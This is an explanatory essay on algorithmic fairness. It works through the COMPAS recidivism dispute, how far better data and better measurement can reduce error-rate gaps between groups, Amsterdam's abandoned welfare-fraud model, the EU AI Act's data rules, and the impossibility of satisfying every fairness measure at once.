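# Why better data and better measurement do not remove all algorithmic unfairness

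## What does it mean to call a prediction unfair, and what would a fix in the data be?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when computer models' predictions are unfair to people, and what to do about it. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, welfare agencies to decide where to send a social worker, and courts in the United States to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers work on the subject. Much of their discussion goes back to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of being arrested again.

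People usually blame unfair predictions on the bad data a model learned from, often correctly, and propose better data as the remedy. It is harder to say how much unfairness bad data explains, because "unfair" and "better data" can each mean several things.

In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) use "bias" neutrally, to mean any systematic departure of a model from a norm. The norm may be statistical, legal or moral, so a model can match its data perfectly and still violate a moral norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative from non-comparative complaints of unfairness. In a comparative complaint, one person or group fares worse than another that is similar in the ways that matter. In a non-comparative complaint, someone fares worse than she ought to, regardless of how others fare, for instance because the tool used to assess her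 is inaccurate or because nobody can explain its result. The common statistical measures of fairness are comparative. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) stressed that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Showing that two rates differ does not settle whether the difference wrongs anyone.

### How a risk model works

The builders of a risk model start from records of past cases. Each record holds *features*, the facts available at the time of prediction, such as age or number of previous arrests. It also holds a *target variable*, or label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect the features to the outcome and produces a rule that gives any new person a *score*. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in their textbook chapter *Classification*, describe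 the ideal score as a kind of lookup table that gives, for each combination of features, the share of people with that combination who have the outcome. A score of 0.6 means that six in ten such people have the outcome, but it does not identify which people they are.

To turn a score into a yes or no, someone sets a *threshold*, and the model flags everyone whose score is above it. Where the threshold should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong flag and a missed case are equally bad, a threshold of one half minimizes the expected number of mistakes, and if wrong flags are worse, the threshold should be higher. By convention, a flag is called a "positive" prediction and a person who has the outcome is called an "actual positive", even when the outcome is something bad, such as an arrest.

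A person or an institution then makes a *decision*. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge, James Babler, sentenced Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools and whom COMPAS had rated a high risk for violent crime. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and the defence had accepted a plea deal. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), Babler overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. He later cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score. The same rating could instead have been used to steer Zilly towards drug treatment, and a wrong rating would then have done him much less harm. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can judge the fairness of a score apart from its use.

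COMPAS uses 137 questions, none of them about race. Defendants answer some, and staff fill in others from criminal records. The tool's general recidivism scale runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to its manual, the scale is meant to predict a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years.

### The measures, from one table of counts

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to later court records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. For its analysis of errors ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more as a flag and every new arrest within two years as the outcome. These are its counts for Black and white defendants:

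| | Not flagged (1–4) | Flagged (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome. Here it is 51 percent for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39 percent for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

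The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives that the tool wrongly flags. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805, or 45 percent. For white defendants the figure is 349 of 1,488, or 23 percent. The *false negative rate* is the share of actual positives that the tool fails to flag. Of the 1,901 Black defendants with a new arrest, COMPAS had failed to flag 532, or 28 percent. For white defendants the figure is 461 of 966, or 48 percent. A tool satisfies *equalized odds* if both rates are equal across groups, so COMPAS does not satisfy it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the term and defined it to mean that the prediction is independent of the group among people with the same actual outcome.

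*Predictive parity* uses the same counts but divides by the number of people flagged. It requires the share of flagged people who are actual positives to be the same in every group. COMPAS comes close to meeting this requirement. Of the 2,174 flagged Black defendants, 1,369 (63 percent) had a new arrest, compared with 505 of the 854 flagged white defendants (59 percent).

*Calibration within groups* applies the same idea at every score. In each group, a share s of the people with risk score s must have the outcome. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so an outsider can only check whether each rank has the same arrest rate in both groups. If it does, replacing each rank with its arrest rate makes the score calibrated. Treated as a crude score with two levels, the table shows arrest rates of 63 and 59 percent for the flagged groups and 35 and 29 percent for the unflagged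 groups, which is roughly but not exactly calibrated. Chouldechova notes that a score can be calibrated at every level and still fail predictive parity, because one group's flagged members may score further above the threshold than the other's.

*Demographic parity* requires flagging the same share of people in every group, whatever they go on to do. COMPAS violated it, flagging 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections. First, an employer could satisfy demographic parity by hiring the same percentage of each group but choosing carefully in one and at random in the other. Second, when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which equalized odds permits. In Broward County, a perfect predictor would have flagged 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants.

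Writers in this literature often confuse denominators, which can reverse a finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. ProPublica made the same mistake in a reply to the maker of COMPAS, where it wrote that 45 percent of higher-risk Black defendants and 23 percent of comparable white defendants were misclassified. Those percentages are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who were flagged as higher risk. Among flagged defendants, the share with no new arrest was higher for white defendants (41 percent, or 349 of 854) than for Black defendants (37 percent, or 805 of 2,174).

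### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's charge, in May 2016, rested on error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants had been flagged nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants had gone unflagged far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica also ran a regression, which found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score after adjustment for prior crimes, later recidivism, age and gender. Because the regression also compares people with the same later record, it is similar to the error-rate complaint, with more controls.

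Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, was formerly called Northpointe. Its *Response to ProPublica* rejects the conclusion of racial bias. The company argued that its scores were equally predictive for both races, and ProPublica quoted it as calling the gap in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers with no stake in the product, reached a similar view in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They found that 29 percent of low-risk white defendants and 35 percent of low-risk Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53 and 56 percent at medium risk, and 73 and 75 percent at high risk. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) reports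 that among defendants with a score of seven, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended.

Some of the objections to ProPublica's method have not held up. Flores and colleagues complained that it reduced a three-level scale to two by combining medium and high scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the disparity grew when only high scores counted as flags. Black defendants without a new offense were then three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Chouldechova also found unequal error rates across the whole range of cutoffs. Flores and colleagues make a stronger objection when they point out that Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after a court had dealt with their case, whereas ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. That is a reason for care in generalising from Broward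 County, but it is also awkward for the county, which was using the scores on such defendants.

ProPublica made mistakes too. Its technical reply wrongly concludes that flagged white defendants were more likely to reoffend than flagged Black defendants. Its own table puts the rates at 59 percent for flagged white defendants and 63 percent for flagged Black defendants. The error came from misreading likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest. A flag multiplies those odds by 1.61 for Black defendants and by 2.23 for white defendants. A judge therefore learns more from a flag on a white defendant, but white defendants start with lower odds.

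None of this affects the main figures, on which the two sides largely agreed. They disagreed about which comparison matters. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge needs a score to mean the same for everyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if equal scores carried different risks in the two groups, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to race. A defendant who will not reoffend is concerned about the chance of being wrongly flagged, and if that chance is higher in one group, its members have done nothing to warrant it. Both demands seem reasonable, but when base rates differ, no imperfect tool can fully meet both, as Kleinberg and colleagues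 and Chouldechova each proved in slightly different forms.

### Fixing the data and fixing the measurement

Critics who call for better data may mean either of two repairs. A *data fix* means collecting more records, more representative records, or more features for each person. A *measurement fix* means replacing or correcting the target variable or the features so that they more closely match what the model's user wants to know. What the user wants to know is often a *construct*, something nobody can observe directly, such as need for care.

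Fazelpour and Danks use the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed. Suppose it surveys students' needs only at the counselling service. The data will omit students who never go there, and the model will probably predict badly for them. Handing out the survey across the campus is a data fix. Now suppose the university has complete records but defines success as first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year that later fade. More records will not help, because they would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. Choosing a different target, perhaps second-year grades, is a measurement fix. Correcting *label bias* is also a measurement fix. Label bias is error in the target variable that differs between groups, as when informal assessments by prejudiced teachers count towards "success".

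For COMPAS, a data fix might mean training on more defendants or asking them better questions. A measurement fix would have to address the use of arrests to measure reoffending, since Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offense.

The data behind the dispute have in fact had a repair of their own. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, discovered that ProPublica had dropped people screened after April 1, 2014 if they had no new arrest, because it could not follow them for two years, but had kept them if they did. This left 998 people in the data who should not have been there, all of them recidivists, and pushed the overall two-year recidivism rate up from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Removing them changes some of the figures a good deal:

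| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The false positive rates could not change, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and Barenstein removed none of them. The false negative rates barely changed, because the recidivists removed had much the same scores as the rest. The correction changed the data used to judge COMPAS but not the tool itself, so it is weak evidence about what better training data would do. But the error was serious, the data set may be the most widely used in the field, and both sides can still make their argument after the correction. If anything, Northpointe's case is slightly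 weaker, because the gap in predictive parity grows from about four points to about six.

Fazelpour and Danks also describe a source of bias other than faulty records. If racism at the university makes it harder for some students to succeed, those students will succeed less often. A model trained on complete records with a sound measure of success will accurately predict this.

Suppose someone carried out both fixes perfectly. The records cover everyone, the target variable is exactly what matters, and the model has the true frequency of the outcome for every combination of features. The model still makes mistakes, because people with the same recorded features go on to do different things. The groups may still have different base rates, and group membership may still correlate with features that affect the outcome. How much unfairness would remain in the model's predictions, and of what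 kind? If none would, unfair prediction can be fixed with money and careful statistics. If some would, the people who build and use these models also have to decide which inequalities to accept and whether to make the prediction at all.

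## How much unfairness can more and better data remove?

More or better data has nearly closed some gaps in error rates between groups and barely changed others, depending on what causes the gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) explain this for error-rate measures such as equalized odds in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, which is also the best argument for trying more data first.

Chen and colleagues object to the common practice of constraining a model, or adjusting its predictions afterwards, until the groups' error rates match. Some of these methods randomize part of the predictions. In a hospital, that would mean deliberately giving some patients a worse assessment of how ill they are, which the researchers call unjustifiable. If the error rates differ because the model has seen too few patients from one group, or has too little information about them, collecting more data can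 narrow the gap and improve the predictions at the same time. Chen and colleagues assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, so their argument does not cover label bias.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a developer trains a model on a sample drawn from the population, then repeats this many times with new samples of the same size. The models will differ somewhat because each was trained on data from different people. Chen and colleagues compare them with the *optimal prediction*, the best prediction possible from the recorded features with unlimited data.

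*Noise* is the error that remains even in the optimal prediction, since people with the same features can have different outcomes. *Bias*, which has a narrow technical meaning here, is error that arises when the majority of the models miss the optimal prediction. This happens, for example, when a developer fits a straight line to a curved relationship. *Variance* is error that arises when a single model departs from the majority because its sample was unlucky. A group's expected error rate is the sum of the three, so the gap between group 0 and group 1 is

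gap = | (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

where N, B and V stand for noise, bias and variance. For yes-or-no predictions the theorem also puts weights on the terms, since a model that departs from a mistaken majority does better for it.

A more flexible model reduces bias, and more records reduce variance, especially records from the group that has fewer. Neither reduces noise, which requires new features that distinguish people who looked alike before. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a developer without new information can bring the expected gap to zero only by making predictions that are worse than optimal. Suppose the best possible use of the features misclassifies 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of another. Even with unlimited records, the gap would still be ten percentage points. Without new features, a developer can close it only by adding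 mistakes, most obviously in the group with the lower error rate.

The differences can also cancel out. If one group has noisier outcomes and the other has fewer records, a small sample can hide a gap between the groups that a larger sample would reveal.

In practice, a group's error rate tends to follow a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of records. The first term shrinks more and more slowly as records accumulate. If β is one half, for example, halving that term takes four times as many records. The constant δ contains the noise and any bias that more records do not remove. Once two groups' error rates are each near their own δ, adding records of the same kind does little to narrow the gap between them.

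Chen and colleagues fitted such curves to a set of 32,561 census records, which developers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their model missed 45 percent of the high-earning women and 39 percent of the high-earning men (false negatives). It wrongly predicted a high income for 3 percent of the lower-earning women and 11 percent of the lower-earning men (false positives). Increasing the training records from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in false negative rates by 40 percent. They estimated that with unlimited records, the gap would be about four points for false negatives and about eight for false positives. The false positive gap was already about eight points, so by this estimate more census records would not reduce it.

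Removing the rest of the gap would require more information about each person. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women and 16 percent of high-earning men, a much larger gap than in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that dividing "manager" into finer categories might help, but they did not test this. They also warn that δ is hard to estimate from samples of a practical size, so a developer often cannot tell how much of a gap more records could remove before collecting them.

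### Face analysis

More records should help most where noise is low, meaning that the features nearly determine the answer, as they often do in photographs. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by skin type and gender. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men, but 20.8 percent (Microsoft), 34.5 percent (Face++) and 34.7 percent (IBM) of the darker-skinned women. Two existing collections of faces that researchers used for testing were about 80 and 86 percent lighter-skinned, so a program could score well on them while often misclassifying darker-skinned women.

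All three companies released new versions, and Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4.1 percent at Face++ and 17.0 percent at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group. Microsoft said that it had broadened its training data and improved the classifier, so better data may not explain all of the improvement. Still, this is a strong example of a gap that people took for a property of the technology and that engineers largely removed within about a year.

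Gaps persist in face recognition, where a program searches a database for a particular person. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of a tool that police used to search their national database. At a low matching threshold, the tool returned a false match in 0.04 percent of searches for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9 percent. These rates are not comparable with those for guessing gender, because the task is different and the rates depend heavily on the threshold. But they show that improvement on one audited task does not carry over to every product that analyses faces.

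### Why a representative sample may be too small

People often ask for training data that represent the population. In a representative sample, a group that makes up 2 percent of the population makes up 2 percent of the sample, which may be very few people.

Chen and colleagues' second data set contains the clinical notes of 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. They used the notes to predict which patients would die in the hospital. Asian patients made up 2.2 percent, or about 570 people, and about 285 of them would have been in the half of the data used for training. If roughly one in ten died, as among the Black and Hispanic patients, the model had fewer than 30 deaths of Asian patients to learn from, and its features were the frequencies of 10,000 words. A pattern specific to Asian patients would be very hard to detect from so few deaths, although the model could learn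 patterns common to all patients from everyone's data.

The remedy is to collect extra records from the small group, which makes the sample less representative. In a third data set, of book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for female authors than for male authors, with mean squared errors of 0.36 and 0.22. Chen and colleagues estimated that targeted sampling of the gender with fewer books might eliminate the difference.

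A group's share of the data is a poor predictor of its error rate, however. In the intensive care data, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they were only 3.4 percent of the total and white patients were 71 percent. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates despite similar death rates. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups. More training data reduced some of the differences between groups, but a hospital could not have found those differences just by counting each group's records.

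### Recidivism in Wisconsin

Predicting crime is a harder test of whether more and better data can remove unfairness, because the noise is high. In *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, Li, Goel and Ash (2022) assembled about 1.5 million criminal cases that ended in conviction in Wisconsin between 2000 and 2018, whereas the ProPublica data on COMPAS cover about 7,000 people. They kept the learning methods fixed and varied the data. Their models predicted whether a defendant would have a new offense within two years of judgment, using the defendant's sex, the type of offense, the number of earlier cases of three kinds, and the ages at judgment and at the first offense. They compared logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can learn more complicated patterns.

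They trained models on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 cases and tested every model on the same reserved cases. For logistic regression, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 cases changed neither accuracy nor fairness. For XGBoost, the smallest training set gave the largest gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants but the smallest gap in false negative rates. Most of these differences were below one percentage point.

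The decomposition makes this unsurprising. With so few features, a thousand cases are probably enough for a model to learn most of what it can from those features, which leaves little variance to remove. A model that takes thousands of words or pixels as input needs far more records to reach that point. The Wisconsin gaps between Black and white defendants were also small from the start, at about three percentage points on either error rate for XGBoost, compared with about twenty for COMPAS in Broward County. Li and colleagues found much larger gaps involving other groups. XGBoost wrongly flagged 33 percent of Native American defendants who did not reoffend and 20 percent of Hispanic defendants who did not. Their experiments on the training data focused on Black and white defendants, so they don't show whether more records would narrow the larger gaps.

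More flexible modelling did not reduce unfairness either. XGBoost was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (66 versus 65 percent) but had larger gaps between groups.

Li and colleagues then changed the make-up of the training data by deleting cases at random. One version had equal numbers of Black and white defendants, and another had equal rates of reoffending in the two groups. A third version, called "balanced outcomes", equalized both, so each group had the same number of reoffenders and the same number of non-reoffenders. This third version produced the most unfair models. Li and colleagues found this surprising and left the explanation to future work.

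The false positive rate for Black defendants depends on the rule the model applies and on the ages and criminal records of the Black defendants who do not reoffend. Balancing the data by deleting cases at random within each race and outcome leaves that mix of ages and records unchanged. It can therefore affect the error rates only through the rule the model learns, and nothing guarantees that the new rule will treat the groups more equally. Balancing also does not change who later comes before the court.

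The years the data came from did matter. Li and colleagues trained models on two consecutive years and tested them on cases from a few years later, moving the window forward through the whole period. The models' overall ability to rank defendants hardly changed, but the gap in false positive rates fell from 8 points at the start to less than 2 at the end. When they tested all the models on one fixed set of cases, those trained on older data were much less fair. The older records are incomplete, which makes defendants' earlier offenses look fewer than they were, and the difference in recidivism between groups shrank over the same years. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Either way, a court that added old cases to enlarge its training data might have made its model worse.

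Adding data on the defendant's neighbourhood, such as median income and population density, made the models fairer, but adding race sometimes increased the gaps without improving accuracy.

### Does knowing more about each person make errors more equal?

In *Informational richness and its impact on algorithmic fairness*, Di Bello and Gong (2023) used a simulation to study the effect of extra features. They define informational richness, roughly, as the number of features in a model that bear on the outcome.

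Each simulated person had 20 attributes, and a weighted sum of these fully determined whether the outcome occurred. Eight of the attributes were distributed differently in the two groups, so the groups had different base rates even though group membership had no direct effect on the outcome. Di Bello and Gong trained a series of models, starting with none of the attributes and adding one at a time, up to all 20.

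With a large training set, adding attributes made the models more accurate and brought them closer to predictive parity. But error rates were equal across groups only when a model had no attributes or all 20. A model with none treats everyone alike, so it is useless for prediction. A model with all 20 makes no mistakes, which is the known exception to the theorems about conflicting fairness measures. Between these extremes, adding an attribute widened the gap in error rates in some cases and narrowed it in others.

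The choice of attributes could even reverse the gap. When Di Bello and Gong used only the twelve attributes that did not differ between groups, the group with the higher base rate had the lower false positive rate and the higher false negative rate, the reverse of what ProPublica found for COMPAS. This is probably because members of that group who avoid the outcome despite unfavourable values on the eight missing attributes usually have favourable values on the other twelve, which are the only ones the model uses. A developer who removes features linked to group membership may therefore create a gap in the opposite direction.

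The simulation shows that extra features can make a model more accurate for both groups while the difference between their error rates grows, but it does not settle how much that difference matters for fairness. Di Bello and Gong conclude that equal error rates deserve little weight as a measure of fairness, partly because pursuing them can mean throwing away useful information. Someone who thinks equal error rates matter can accept the simulation and conclude instead that richer data do not reliably produce fairness, so developers will have to pursue it by other means.

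Di Bello and Gong concede that their set-up is idealized and that the steady improvement appears only when the added features are true causes of the outcome and the developer has specified the model well. Irrelevant features did not improve accuracy. More features also require more records, because the more precisely a model describes someone, the fewer other people match the description. This problem becomes severe in a training set of only 100 people.

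They also ran a version in which the attributes fixed only the probability of the outcome, so two people with identical attributes could have different outcomes. Accuracy and every measure of fairness got worse. Gaps remained even in the model with all 20 attributes, and Di Bello and Gong suggest that developers should aim for this remaining disparity instead of zero. Real outcomes such as reoffending are surely closer to this version, at least given what an institution could record about a person.

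### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had money and expert advice, and it wanted to be fair, when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* describes how the city tried to avoid a repeat of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, in which an algorithm played a leading role, authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned. Trouw, a Dutch newspaper, worked with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and with MIT Technology Review, which published Guo and Geiger (2025), *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

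The technical details come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check used 15 features, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, and it sent every application with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, but they did not reject these applications automatically. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

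The city trained the model on past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the applications in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population. The training data therefore poorly represented the people on whom the city meant to use the model.

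As its measure of fairness the city chose the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden and that groups should bear it equally. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and other measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
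| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

If the labels are accurate, these figures imply base rates of about 47 percent for Dutch and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate, but flags on its members are more often correct.

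The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants seemingly less often than Dutch ones.

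To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other applications, it did the opposite. Much like the balancing in the Wisconsin experiments, reweighting adds no information and can only change the rule the model learns. It succeeded on the test data, where the two nationality groups ended up with almost the same false positive share. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register that, on almost all sensitive characteristics, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did.

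From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations went up, but each was only about as likely to find something as under the old process.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low, as one would expect from a model trained on data in which more than half the cases were positive. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have suited the earlier applicants and overcorrected for the new ones. With only three months of applications, chance may also have contributed.

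Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros over several years, and that a council of welfare recipients the city consulted had sharply criticized the project. Officials ended the project under growing political pressure, when the model was neither fair by their own measure nor better than the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports dates the decision to late November 2023 in its methodology and to autumn 2024 in its overview.

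Amsterdam never really fixed its data, so its failure does not show that a data fix was impossible. The city could have collected a random sample of applications and had several people label each one, which would have addressed the unrepresentative records and some of the subjectivity in the labels. It did not do this, and doing so would have meant investigating many people whom nobody suspected.

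### What European law requires of training data

The European Union's AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system is intended to be used on, and must reflect the setting in which the system will operate. A provider that trained a model on Amsterdam's past investigations would have trouble meeting that last condition.

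Article 10 also covers how providers handle data. They must examine data sets for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate measures against those biases, and identify gaps in the data. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, so the article partly addresses measurement. But it does not limit the difference in error rates between groups or choose among measures of fairness. A provider with excellent data could still have to decide whether to equalize false positive rates or positive predictive values across groups.

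These obligations do not bind providers yet. They were due to apply to most stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

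### The cost of collecting sensitive data

Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing, or guessing, who belongs to which group. But someone who wanted to discriminate on purpose would also need records of ethnicity, religion or health, and European data protection law restricts the use of such records because of risks like this. Some institutions have never checked their models for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

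The 2026 regulation moved the AI Act's exception for bias correction into a new Article 4a and widened it. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must control access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a now also allows, but does not require, developers and users of other AI systems to do this under the same conditions. The EU's data protection authorities had called for a strict necessity test in a January 2026 joint opinion, as the National Law Review reported.

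Deleting group data after correcting a bias makes it harder to keep checking a model. In Amsterdam, a new bias in the opposite direction appeared after the city had corrected the first one. A provider that has deleted its group data may need to collect them again to notice such a problem.

Collecting more data also tends to burden the people for whom the model works badly, since their records are the ones missing. Di Bello and Gong oppose gathering extra data only about selected groups, because this could increase surveillance of communities that are already marginalized. In 2019, for example, IBM released a collection of about a million faces, meant to make face analysis programs more accurate across different kinds of people. IBM had taken the photographs from Flickr, and NBC News found that people in them had not been told their pictures were being used.

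Privacy law can also hinder outside scrutiny. Amsterdam was willing to let outsiders examine its model but could not legally share individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, and when the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

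## Why can no data set satisfy every fairness measure at once?

With rare exceptions, even an institution with flawless records cannot satisfy all the common fairness measures if the groups it assesses have different base rates. Chouldechova proved this for yes-or-no flags, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved it for scores at about the same time. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the problem back to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

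### One equation for flags

Chouldechova's proof is a matter of counting people. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them are actual positives. A tool misses a share FNR of these (the false negative rate) and correctly flags the other (1 − FNR)pN. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who are actual positives. If PPV is 70 percent, there are 30 wrong flags for every 70 correct ones. In general, the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N actual negatives gives the false positive rate:

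FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any tool and any group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) confirms this with line-by-line algebra. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, each of the last two factors is the same for both groups. The first factor, the odds of the outcome, is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so that group also has the higher false positive rate.

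Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and that a tool has a PPV of 70 percent and a false negative rate of 30 percent in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Actual negatives | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Among people who will not have the outcome, the tool flags those in group A more than twice as often as those in group B. Yet a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of people who will have the outcome in each.

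Chouldechova describes three ways to adjust such a tool, each of which gives up one of the equalities. The first accepts unequal false positive rates, as in the table. The second accepts unequal false negative rates. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 12.9 percent while keeping its PPV at 70 percent would mean missing 70 percent of the group's actual positives instead of 30 percent. Chouldechova calculated that the same adjustment on the COMPAS data would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 percent to about 70 percent. The third accepts unequal PPVs. If group B's false positive rate rose to 30 percent to match group A's, 210 of its 420 flags would be wrong, and its PPV would fall to 50 percent. Chouldechova thinks the third way may be the best in some cases. A developer can do this by setting a different threshold for each group.

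These differences can directly cause unequal punishment. Suppose a court gives every flagged defendant a longer sentence and everyone else a shorter one. Chouldechova shows that the groups' average sentences for people who do not reoffend then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. If a flag adds 12 months, non-reoffenders serve an average of 3.6 extra months in group A and 1.5 in group B.

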